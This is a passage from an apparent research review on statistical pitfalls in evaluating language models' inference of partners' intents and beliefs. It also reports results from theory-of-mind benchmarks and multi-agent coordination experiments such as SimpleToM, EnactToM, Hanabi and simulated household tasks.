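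Saad and colleagues report 640 responses in total, which implies that they ran each model once per prompt and scenario, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. If GPT-4o had still got just one of the eight scenarios that the worked examples fixed wrong, the p-value would have been 0.070. That is a realistic possibility, since a model's score can change noticeably from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, notes that a model's scores can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

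The paper also applies McNemar's test nine times, to three yes-or-no measures for each of three models, and each additional test makes a significant result by chance more likely. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies it to a family of 40 paired comparisons. If it were applied to Tomcat's results, GPT-4o's gain in whole plans, from five right to 15, would remain significant (corrected p = 0.018), but its gain in intent accuracy would not (corrected p = 0.31).

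There is good evidence that the longer prompt helped GPT-4o plan, and weaker evidence that it helped it infer intents. This doesn't show that inferring an intent works better than direct prediction, because both prompts include an instruction to infer which gem the principal wants.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "as good as people"

Saad and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 perform comparably to people when given the worked examples. They base this partly on tests that found no significant difference, such as the one for GPT-4o's intent accuracy (p = 0.823).

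But a small test often misses a real difference. GPT-4o got 17 out of 20 right, which gives a Wilson interval of 64% to 95%, so its true accuracy could be well below people's 80% or well above it. With the commonsense prompt, DeepSeek-R1 inferred 60% of intents, 20 points fewer than people, and even that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.053). It also got 55% of whole plans right against people's 71%, which the paper describes as "on par with human participants" because the p-value was 0.192.

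To show that an agent is about as good as people, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would be too small to matter, then use the data to rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds before testing. GPT-4o scored 4.6 points above people. The 90% interval, which is standard for this kind of test, runs from about 9 points below people to 18 points above, so the result wouldn't establish equivalence with a bound of ten points. If an agent were exactly as good as people, a researcher would need roughly 140 independent scenarios for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that bound, even if they already knew people's average precisely.

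It would also be fairer to compare accuracy on each scenario separately, since people's accuracy ranged from 56% to 93% across scenarios. The published tests treat the 520 human responses as independent, but each person gave ten of them, and people who misunderstood the task probably got several scenarios wrong because of it.

### How much information one session holds

Actions in the same recorded session depend on each other. For example, a Follower in the Map Task may send a message before every stroke throughout a session. Whether a predictor picks up that one habit then affects its accuracy on many actions. Two hundred actions from three people are therefore much weaker evidence about people in general than 200 actions from 200 people.

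The usual correction is the *design effect*,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of items per session and $\rho$ is the correlation between items from the same session. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be about equally informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that even weak correlations matter when the groups are large. With 25 items per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

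Suppose a held-out set contains 200 actions from three people, and the correlation between actions by the same person is $\rho = 0.05$. Each person contributes about 67 actions, so the design effect is 1 + 66 × 0.05, or about 4.3, and the 200 actions give about as much information as 47 independent ones. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 under the formula that assumes independent actions.

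Recording the same three people for longer would hardly help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that the effective number of items in a group can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the group, however many items it contains. With $\rho = 0.05$, the limit is 20 per person, or 60 for three people. The paper studies a more extreme case, in which a model rates the same item repeatedly. For the model with the most strongly correlated ratings, going from 10 ratings to 20 raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

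A correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and the correlation can be higher in sessions with people. *Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior* (2026) estimates the effective sample size for Implicit Association Tests, in which people quickly sort words or pictures. Each session was equivalent to only about five independent trials, on a cautious estimate that uses the most strongly correlated measurement. In text benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions could triple the standard error. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

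### Six sessions of the Map Task

Chen and colleagues held out three sessions in each condition. Their reported averages imply about 750 test actions in all. Guides can only send messages, so the test of action types rests on three Followers who worked with the Guide watching and three who worked unseen. If Followers wrote half of the messages, each group took about 260 or 270 actions. If actions in the same session have a correlation of 0.05, each group's actions provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. Session lengths also varied widely, which lowers the effective number further because one long session can dominate the average.

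When two prompts are compared, the error of the gap depends on how correlated the differences between their results are within a session. If a Follower is easy to predict with either prompt, that effect largely cancels out, and the error of the gap can be much smaller than the error of each accuracy. But if one prompt suits that Follower's habits better, its advantage will recur throughout the session. The published tables don't include standard errors or results by session, so readers can't tell how large this effect was. The average three-point gain from predicting a mental model could easily be chance. Even Claude's 13-point gain, the largest of eight, comes from three Followers and could largely reflect one of them.

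A sign test is cruder but needs no assumption about the correlation. It counts how often each prompt was the more accurate one in a session and compares that count with fair coin tosses. Even if the same prompt is more accurate in all three sessions, the p-value is 0.25, so three sessions can never give a significant result with this test. With all six sessions, the result is significant only if the same prompt is more accurate in every one, which gives a p-value of 0.031.

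Chen and colleagues also chose the test sessions to be typical. In each condition, they compared every possible set of three sessions and picked the one whose mix of actions and labels best matched the remaining sessions. This was a sensible precaution against an odd test set, and the choice didn't depend on how well any model performed. But the usual error formulas assume a random draw, and sessions chosen this way can't show how much results would vary with less typical pairs.

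### How test answers leak into training and prompts

All of these calculations assume that the predictor hasn't seen the test items before. If it has, the measured accuracy is too high, and more data doesn't fix that.

The most obvious leak occurs when actions from the same session appear in both the training and held-out sets. A trained predictor can then learn one person's habits, or how one game went, and score well on that session's held-out actions without predicting a new partner's actions any better. Chen and colleagues avoided this by keeping each session entirely in one set.

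Overlapping histories make the leak worse. Suppose a researcher cuts a 400-step Overcooked game into 20-step windows, with a new window starting at every step. Neighboring windows share 19 of their 20 steps and usually have the same intent label. If the researcher randomly assigns 80% of the windows to training, a test window with two neighbors has a 96% chance of having at least one of them in the training set. The predictor can do well by finding that near-copy and repeating its label. Copying helps more with intents than with single moves because intents last longer, so overlap alone can create an accuracy gap in favor of intents.

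Even when the data are split by pair, the training and test sets share the same task. The Map Task paper shows a single map for Guides and a single one for Followers, so the fine-tuned models were apparently tested on the map they had trained on. Their scores measure how well they predict new people on a familiar map, and some of their success at drawing may come from having learned the route. The models that were only prompted did not have this advantage.

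Test items can also leak into a prompt, even when nobody trains a model. If a researcher repeatedly reads the model's mistakes and adds rules to prevent them, the prompt comes to fit those particular items. Merging two intent categories because the model keeps confusing them has the same effect. Saad and colleagues settled on seven examples through "iterative testing", after finding that more didn't help, and chose the extra rules through prompt engineering. They describe this tuning only for the longer prompt, so if they used any of the 20 scenarios for it, that prompt's measured advantage is too large.

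Worked examples can also be too close to the test. Tomcat's rules include an example in which two red doors block a gem, so an agent asked for "the red key" should bring two. The first test scenario appears to use the same grid, with the same dimensions, the same numbers of keys and doors, and red keys in the same places. The principal asks for "a red key", and the right response is again to bring two. This overlap doesn't explain the difference between the prompts, since both include the example, and it didn't help DeepSeek-R1, which brought only one key under either prompt. Still, the scenario is a poor test of whether an agent can work out the answer for itself. The scenarios also aren't fully independent, because four of the 16 grids appear twice among the 20 scenarios.

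Reporting only the best of many attempts has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts that all have a true accuracy of 50%, each on its own set of 100 items. The best will score about 58% on average, or about 67% if each set has only 20 items. Testing all ten prompts on the same items reduces this inflation, because their chance errors are then partly correlated, but doesn't eliminate it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that ranking claims need both a paired analysis and a correction for the number of comparisons.

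### Getting more from few sessions

How a researcher splits the data should depend on what they want to claim. To claim that a predictor works with new partners, they have to put all of a pair's data in either the training set or the test set. If the claim also covers new tasks, they have to test on a map, recipe or floor plan that never appeared in training. With five Overcooked floor plans, for example, they can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every plan.

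Rotating the test set also uses more of the data for testing. Chen and colleagues tested on one choice of three sessions, but they could have fine-tuned several times, leaving out different pairs each time, until they had tested on every session once. Prompted models don't train on the sessions, so the researchers could have tested them on all 25 without rotating, apart from any sessions they used to write the prompts. That would roughly halve the standard error. Scores from rotated test sets aren't independent, though, when the training sets share sessions, so a researcher can't treat them as separate experiments.

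To estimate the error of a gap, a researcher can resample whole sessions. Each resample draws as many sessions as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and the gap is recalculated. After thousands of resamples, the spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on which pairs took part. With three sessions there are only ten possible combinations, so the spread is not very informative. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for small sets in general, both resampling and the standard formula for grouped questions give intervals that are too narrow. In their simulations of grouped data, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every size they tried. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers always to report the number of groups and the correlation within them, which would at least let readers adjust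 for the grouping themselves.

Researchers have less room to choose a favorable result if they fix the analysis before anyone looks at the test set. This means writing down the prompts, the intent categories, the main comparison, the statistical test and the smallest gap they would care about. They can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those results as exploratory.

Running each item several times and averaging the answers reduces the noise that comes from the model. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The 1,980 answers still cover only 198 questions, so they are not 1,980 independent results. Running each Tomcat scenario ten times would show whether GPT-4o's result of eight fixes and one break is stable on those scenarios, but testing whether the longer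 prompt helps on other grids would require more grids.

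## Tests that compare what a model infers with what it predicts or does

An agent that has correctly inferred its partner's intent still has to predict what the partner will do, then choose a suitable action. A model can fail at either step, and researchers have tested the two separately. Most of the tests are about what a person knows or believes, not what they intend. Predicting an action from beliefs is much like predicting it from intent, since actions depend on both. For example, a cook who wants a plate will walk to wherever they think the plates are.

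### From what someone knows to what they will do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested 21 language models on 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody is missing an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes it from the supermarket shelf to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to work out that she can't see into a closed can. Each story comes with three questions:

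- *Mental state*: is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No.)
- *Behavior*: will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay.)
- *Judgment*: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The behavior question has two options and measures action accuracy. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three crowdworkers accepted. To accept a story, a worker had to agree, among other things, that the person would take the expected action only if unaware of the fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

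| Model | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Most of the large models scored at least 30 points lower on the behavior question than on the mental-state question. GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 34 points lower. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.5 (29 points), DeepSeek-R1 (24), o3-mini (19) and o1-preview (12).

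Guessing would give 50% on every question, so a judgment score of 10% means the model is reliably wrong. The models seem to answer using facts from the story that the character doesn't know. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. Even when it was told to think step by step, its reasoning was that the neighbor's main concern would be safety, and it didn't address how the neighbor could know about the snake.

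The mental-state scores probably overstate how well models track what people know. In every story, the person doesn't know the key fact, so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B scored 92% on this question, while the larger 3B version scored 62%, which looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than a better grasp of what people know. Gu and colleagues used only false beliefs because a model can predict a well-informed person's behavior from the facts alone. That justifies the choice for the behavior question, but the mental-state question also needs stories in which the person knows the fact, such as one where Mary has seen the mold.

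### What a reminder changes

Gu and colleagues also repeated the behavior question with the mental-state question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt. This is close to how a deployed system would use inferred intent to predict actions, except that the model infers a belief instead of an intent. The table shows the percentage of behavior questions answered correctly with this reminder and with two kinds of step-by-step reasoning, one generic and one that tells the model to think about what each person is aware of.

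| Model | No help | Generic reasoning | Reminder | Reasoning about awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 | 92.7 |

The reminder beat generic reasoning by 20 to 32 points. But in the Map Task, inferring the partner's mental model did no better than ordinary chain of thought, probably because it narrowed down the next step much less than awareness does in the test with the reminder.

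The reminder also gives the model a hint, because the question about mold picks out the one fact that matters. An agent in a kitchen would have to think of that question itself. A system prompt that mentioned people's mental states in general changed behavior accuracy by −2 to +6 points. Adding an instruction to consider what each person is or isn't aware of raised accuracy by 19 to 25 points compared with no help, which is more than half of the reminder's gain. Much of the reminder's benefit therefore comes from directing the model's attention to awareness.

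The content of the reminder seems to matter too. GPT-3.5 got only 36.5% of the mental-state questions right, so most of its reminders were false. Its accuracy in predicting behavior rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%. But GPT-3.5 is a much weaker model, which could explain part of the difference.

With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on judgment rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, while GPT-4o scored 42.2% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 25.8%. Adding the instruction to reason about awareness brought all three models above 90%.

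### The explicit-to-applied gap

In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked for the cause of this drop. They define the *explicit-to-applied gap* as

$$\text{accuracy on explicit questions} - \text{accuracy on applied questions}.$$

Explicit questions ask the model to identify a mental state, and applied questions require the model to use one. The accuracy gap between them can be near zero whether the model does well or badly on both, so any report of the gap has to include both accuracies.

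Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap between mental-state and behavior accuracy. A model might lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it might have the relevant knowledge but not use it unless prompted. To test these explanations, they gave three small models different kinds of help. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behavior questions. A reminder raised its behavior accuracy to 63.2%. Before some tests, they briefly trained a few added weights on one answered question from a similar story. This raised behavior accuracy to 37.1% alone and to 69.7% with the reminder.

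Saxena and colleagues conclude that part of the gap comes from knowledge the models don't use by default. They add that improvement with help doesn't prove the models had the knowledge beforehand, and that the remaining errors don't prove a fixed limit. The results with reminders support their conclusion better than those with answered examples, because the ordinary action is the right answer to every behavior question and one answered example can reveal that pattern. Adding such an example to the prompt raised Llama's behavior accuracy to 66.0% but cut its judgment accuracy from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the gain probably didn't come from a better understanding of what Mary knows.

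The gap was also much smaller on other benchmarks. On SimpleToM it ranged from 21 to 72 points, with behavior and judgment pooled. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories about people moving objects, it ranged from −1 to 9 points. On DynToM, which follows two characters through five scenes, it ranged from −7 to 14. But the "applied" questions on OpenToM and DynToM are harder questions about mental states, such as how a character's belief changes between scenes. They don't ask for a prediction of behavior, so the results are little evidence of how well a model can use an inferred mental state to predict a partner's next action.

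The three models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The newest, GPT-oss-20B, scored 100% on mental states, 69.6% on behavior and 3.1% on judgment. Together with GPT-5's 34-point drop, these scores show that models released in August 2025 still had the gap. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it's unclear how much of the gap remains in them.

### From a prediction to a suitable action

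Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, studied the second step. They call the ability to predict others *literal theory of mind* and the ability to adapt to them *functional theory of mind*. Literal theory of mind covers both intent accuracy and action accuracy. They measure functional theory of mind by *regret*, the reward that the best possible play against this partner would have earned minus the reward the agent earned:

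$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t).$$

In the simplest experiment, Llama 2 70B played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a player who always made the same move. A win earned 1 point and a defeat lost 1 point, so random play has an average regret (the shortfall from winning every round) of 1.0 per round. The model predicted the other player's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.048 per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, about the same as random play. A simple program that learned from the results of past rounds had a regret of 0.083.

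The same gap between prediction and action appeared in the Battle of the Sexes, a cooperative game in which both players do best by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Mixtral 8x7B predicted its partner correctly 97.3% of the time. Its regret was 2.055 per round, but would have been 0.216 if it had acted on its predictions.

In these experiments the model predicted and played in response to separate prompts, so it might not have had its prediction available when it chose a move. Riemer and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3 70B the other player's actual next move, which is more useful than knowing the player's true intent. In rock, paper, scissors its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximizing reward. With step-by-step reasoning and no information about the next move, it was 0.213. Better prediction couldn't have removed the regret that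 remained when the model was given the move. Leaving the table of payoffs out of the prompt lowered regret further, to 0.103, so some of the regret seems to come from difficulty handling a long prompt.

These are old models, and a reasoning model did much better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a regret of 0.074 against the one-move player, slightly lower than the simple program's. Yet it predicted that player's moves correctly only 63.7% of the time, and acting on those predictions would have given a regret of 0.544. It could play the right reply without being able to report the prediction behind it. When the other player used a tit-for-tat strategy, the model's regret rose to 0.906.

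High accuracy in predicting a partner's actions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good play. Prediction errors also differ in how much they hurt the team. If an agent should fetch an onion whether its partner moves left or stands still, confusing those two actions lowers its accuracy but doesn't hurt the team.

### Belief questions and finished tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) makes the same comparison in a simulated household. Two or more agents, usually three, have to open, close or move objects. Each agent has private information, may be barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages.

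In one task, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. Only the first agent knows which cabinet, but it can't enter the kitchen. It spent 15 turns on other jobs while the second agent guessed a cabinet and told the third to put the frame there. The first agent didn't send the right cabinet number until the episode was nearly over. To succeed, it had to realize early that the others didn't know which cabinet to use, and treat telling them as urgent.

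A task counts as solved if every object is in the required state at the end. After the episode, each agent also answers a question about what another agent knows, such as what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in. Juneja and colleagues call the first measure functional and the second literal, so "literal" here covers reporting beliefs but not predicting actions.

On the hard set of tasks, seven models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions and 0.0% on reproducible task success. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the first is an average over single runs, while the second uses Pass^3, which counts a task only if the model solves it in all three of its runs. A model that solves a task in half of its runs would pass this test one time in eight, and one that solves it in 5% of its runs would pass about once in 8,000. The table below gives both measures for both abilities,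 averaged over the seven models from the published results.

| Hard tasks | Belief questions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single runs | 45.0% | 5.2% |
| Right in all three runs | 16.4% | 0.0% |

The difference is still large on either measure. Judging by the percentages, each model attempted 40 of the 150 hard tasks, and a score of zero out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Three of the seven models were missing some runs, which Juneja and colleagues counted as failures.

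A coding agent wrote the new tasks after seeing examples, and existing models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. On the standard tasks, the seven models averaged 19.1% on belief questions and 18.7% on task success in single runs, so there was almost no gap overall, though both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions. On the hard set, task success was lower and belief accuracy was more than twice as high. The hard set therefore shows that models can answer belief questions and still fail to coordinate, but the size of the gap partly reflects a search for tasks that models fail.

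The timing of the questions could also widen the gap, because an agent answers them after it has seen every message and result but has to act before it has seen them all.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knows what, such as withholding a fact or sending scarce messages to the wrong teammate. In eight of the 40, an agent did its physical job but never made sure the right teammate knew. Success depends only on the state of the objects, so this omission can explain a failure only if another agent needed the information to act.

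### Hints and scores in Hanabi

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between inferring intent and team outcome across 14 models. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build stacks of cards in order, but nobody can see their own hand. They depend on a limited number of hints from teammates about a card's color or number, so a good player considers why a teammate chose a particular hint at that moment.

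Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down its interpretation of the reason. A language model scored how well these texts matched. The first-order score compares the recipient's interpretation with the hinter's actual reason, so it is a graded measure of intent accuracy. The second-order score compares the recipient's interpretation with the one the hinter expected.

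Across the models, game score correlated at 0.76 with the first-order score and at 0.58 with the second-order score. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. But with 14 models, the 95% intervals run from about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first correlation and from about 0.07 to 0.85 for the second, so the data don't establish which is stronger.

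General ability could produce both correlations. A more capable model is better at explaining hints, remembering which cards are gone, judging when a play is safe and following the rules. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest first-order score (62.0 out of 100) and the lowest game score (3.5), while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest scores on both (87.1 and 30.0). These two models differ in almost everything, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reading hints.

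Models with similar first-order scores could also play very differently. Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.7 on interpreting hints and Qwen3-8B scored 82.3, yet their game scores were 7.2 and 22.9. Something other than inferring intent, as measured here, mainly explains why Qwen3-8B played better. Separating the effect of inferring intent from that of other abilities would take an experiment that changes only the agent's partner model, as some live trials do.

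### Prompt format and task difficulty

These gaps could come from how researchers asked the questions, or from one question being harder than the other. The reported controls partly support these explanations.

Gu and colleagues tried several wordings of the judgment question, including whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay. Three large models stayed below 30% on all of them, so one unlucky phrasing doesn't explain the low scores. The method of extracting an answer matters more. Gu and colleagues asked models to reply with a letter, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer. On nominally the same stories, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 23.4% on judgment with the first method and 74.0% with the second, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54.6% to 26.2%. The drop in accuracy from mental state to behavior questions shrank from 51 points to 33 for Qwen and grew from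 50 to 71 for Llama. The drop appears under both methods, but its size in a small model depends too much on the method to be informative.

In the repeated games, changing the prompt could reverse the gap between predicting and acting. In rock, paper, scissors, Mixtral predicted 96.7% of moves correctly when it continued the record of play, but 33.5% when it had to reason step by step first. With step-by-step reasoning, its actual regret was 0.648, lower than the 0.998 it would have had by acting on its predictions. Studies that each used only one of these prompts would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model was better at predicting or acting.

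Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the results on SimpleToM. If the judgment question were too hard for a model, the model would guess and score about 50%, not 10%. The stories also aren't hard for people, whose accuracy on a sample of 50 stories dropped far less between the three questions than the models' did.

On DynToM, trouble reasoning about mental states explains models' errors better than trouble inferring them. Saxena and colleagues gave models a table with the correct mental states for every scene, so the models only had to work out how the states related or changed. Overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. Guessing would give about 14%. Most of the errors remained when the models did not have to infer the states.

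For the household tasks, Juneja and colleagues first ran each task with all private information revealed to every agent, and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically unsolvable. The tested agents then got twice as many turns and messages as that run had needed. The check rules out impossible tasks, but agents may still often fail the remaining tasks for ordinary reasons, such as searching the wrong room, even with full information. To separate those failures from failures to use what a teammate knows, each model would also have to attempt the same tasks three times with full information, scored by the same rule.

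## Experiments that change the partner model and measure the team's result

An experimenter can test whether a partner model helps a team by running the same agent on the same tasks and changing only how it models its partner. Two experiments from October 2026 come close to this. In one, agents doing housework completed fewer tasks when they had to predict their partner's next action. In the other, researchers trained an agent to anticipate its partner's reasoning in Overcooked, and its team scored higher.

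### Housework with and without forced prediction

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues put two copies of a language model in a simulated house, one playing a robot and the other a human. The pair had to complete 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. The tasks came from *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark of 100,000 tasks described in ordinary language. Both agents knew the rooms and furniture from the start but had to find the objects, and they couldn't send each other messages. After each action, an agent wrote some brief reasoning and chose its next action, such as exploring the bedroom or picking up a cup. Only the agent playing the human could clean, fill or pour things, or switch them on and off.

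The researchers switched three features on or off:

- *Seeing the partner*: while the two were in the same room, each agent received a description of what the other was visibly doing, such as walking in the hallway.
- *Sharing objects*: when the two met in a room, the program merged their records of where objects were.
- *Forced prediction*: before choosing its own action, each agent had to predict its partner's next action, and the prompt told it to take that prediction into account.

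They ran all eight combinations with four language models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed without forced prediction, then the percentage with it.

| Model | Neither kind of information | Sharing objects | Seeing the partner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 / 55.0 | 54.3 / 56.2 | 58.8 / 56.6 | 62.3 / 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 / 72.9 | 76.9 / 72.1 | 76.2 / 72.5 | 77.5 / 72.8 |
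| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 / 76.0 | 79.9 / 75.8 | 81.2 / 79.1 | 81.1 / 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 / 75.2 | 82.2 / 75.6 | 83.6 / 78.4 | 82.4 / 80.0 |

Forced prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. The exception was the smallest model with shared objects only, where success rose by 1.9 points, less than one standard error. Across all 16, success fell by an average of 3.9 points.

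Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each combination only once, so differences of a few points between two runs could be chance. They rely instead on how often the drop recurs. If prediction made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least 15 of 16 would go the same way about once in 2,000 times (p = 0.0005). But they aren't independent, because they all use the same tasks and each model appears in four of them. If each model counts once, by its average, success fell for all four models, and the same test gives p = 0.125. But that test ignores the size of the drops, and DeepSeek's drop of 7.1 points is nearly four standard errors. The evidence that forced prediction hurt some of these models is therefore strong, but four models are too few to establish that it would hurt most others.

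Information about the partner helped more than forced prediction. Without forced prediction, seeing the partner cut the share of unnecessary rearrangements from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini and from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek. Sharing objects shortened both models' episodes by about a quarter. Neither feature changed either model's success rate by more than 1.3 points. The smallest model did worse with shared objects alone, perhaps because objects appeared or moved in its records with no sign that the partner was using them.

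Finding the harm from forced prediction required live play. With both kinds of information, the Llama 70B robot named the right type of action for its partner 55.5% of the time by a lenient standard, up from 38.5% with neither. In a test on recorded behavior, that gain would have made the partner model look useful. In live play, the same predictions accompanied a fall in success from 77.5% to 72.8%. Every condition used the same 1,000 tasks, so a harder set of tasks can't explain the fall. The measured effect also includes whatever each agent did in response to the other.

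### Why predicting might do harm

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents commit too early to their predictions. For example, an agent might predict that its partner will fetch the last plate, treat that job as done and move on. If the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches the plate.

Some of the data fit this explanation. The share of unnecessary rearrangements fell under forced prediction in 11 of the 16 comparisons, as one would expect if agents gave way to each other more often. DeepSeek's losses in success also shrank as its predictions improved. With no information, its robot named the right type of action 27.9% of the time and success fell by 7.1 points. The figures were 37.1% and 6.6 points with shared objects, 43.8% and 5.2 points with a visible partner, and 49.0% and 2.4 points with both. But the Llama models show no such pattern, and the share of unnecessary rearrangements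 rose in three of Llama 70B's four comparisons, which doesn't suggest that its agents gave way too much.

An experimenter could test the explanation directly by supplying the predictions and varying how often they are right. They could also check whether the jobs left unfinished in failed episodes were ones that an agent had expected its partner to do.

Missing information about the house explains at most part of the drop in success. When the researchers gave the two Llama models complete and current knowledge of every object, forced prediction still lowered success in all four comparisons. The smaller model's success fell 6.2 points when it couldn't see its partner's state and 2.3 points when it could, about the same as before. The larger model's fell only 1.6 and 0.6 points in the same two conditions, which could easily be chance.

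The instruction to predict also made the prompt longer and added a list of the partner's possible actions. Agents in every condition could write at most 250 tokens before acting, so under forced prediction they had to fit their reasoning about two agents, a prediction and their own choice within that limit. Some of the loss may come from having less room to think about their own job. A control could give agents the same list and have them write something of equal length that doesn't predict the partner.

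Another possible cause is that both agents had to predict at once. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can prevent coordination. In its simplest game, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds and score only when their choices differ. Both start from the same choice. An agent that predicts its partner expects the partner to switch, so it stays put. When both agents predicted, both stayed put and the pair earned 0 points. Pairs with only one predictor earned the maximum of 75.

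The same thing happened in an Overcooked kitchen that Mu and colleagues had made symmetrical. Two predictors averaged 96.4 steps, counting each failure as the 100-step limit, while a predictor paired with a non-predictor averaged about 44. Two non-predictors never finished, so the poor results came from two agents reasoning alike rather than from prediction itself. The effect of prediction also depends on the game. With three options and more randomness in the agents' choices, two predictors earned 54.3 points instead of 0.

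The household agents had different roles and abilities, which should make such standoffs rarer. They also managed well enough when neither had to predict the other. But Szlatincsán and colleagues always turned prediction on for both agents, never just one. Letting only the robot predict would show how much of the loss comes from two agents trying to predict each other.

Another limit is that the simulated human used the same language model as the robot, and people may behave quite differently. A person might notice the forgotten plate and fetch it, or might be more annoyed by a robot that keeps waiting for them. *PARTNR* reports that language models paired with real people needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together, and about 1.1 times as many as one person working alone.

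Most importantly for comparing intents with actions, no agent had to state its partner's intent. The experiment compares requiring agents to predict their partner's next action with letting them think about their partner as they liked, which they did in 10% to 53% of their reasoning steps. Requiring them to state an intent might have worked better than requiring an action prediction, since "bringing the plates to the kitchen" stays true for longer than "picking up a plate". But it might also have worked worse, because an agent that wrongly believes its partner is handling all the plates leaves more undone than one that is wrong about a single plate.

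### How the scoring rule makes the accuracy

The two household agents finished their actions at different times, so the partner was usually in the middle of an action when an agent made a prediction. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore scored each prediction in two ways. Under the *lenient* score, a prediction is correct if it matches the partner's current or next action. Under the *strict* score, it must match the next one. For example, if the partner is carrying a cup to a table, "go to the table" is correct only under the lenient score, while "place the cup on the table" is correct under both.

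Each action also has a type, such as "place", and parameters, such as which object goes where. A whole action is right only if both parts are, so

$$\text{Acc(type and parameters)} = \text{Acc(type)} \times \text{Acc(parameters given type)}.$$

The last term is the share of predictions with the right type that also have all parameters right. The table applies this to the predictions the Llama 70B robot made when it had both kinds of information. All figures are percentages.

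| Scoring | Type | Parameters given type | Type and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 55.5 | 61.4 | 34.1 |
| Strict | 35.4 | 65.5 | 23.2 |

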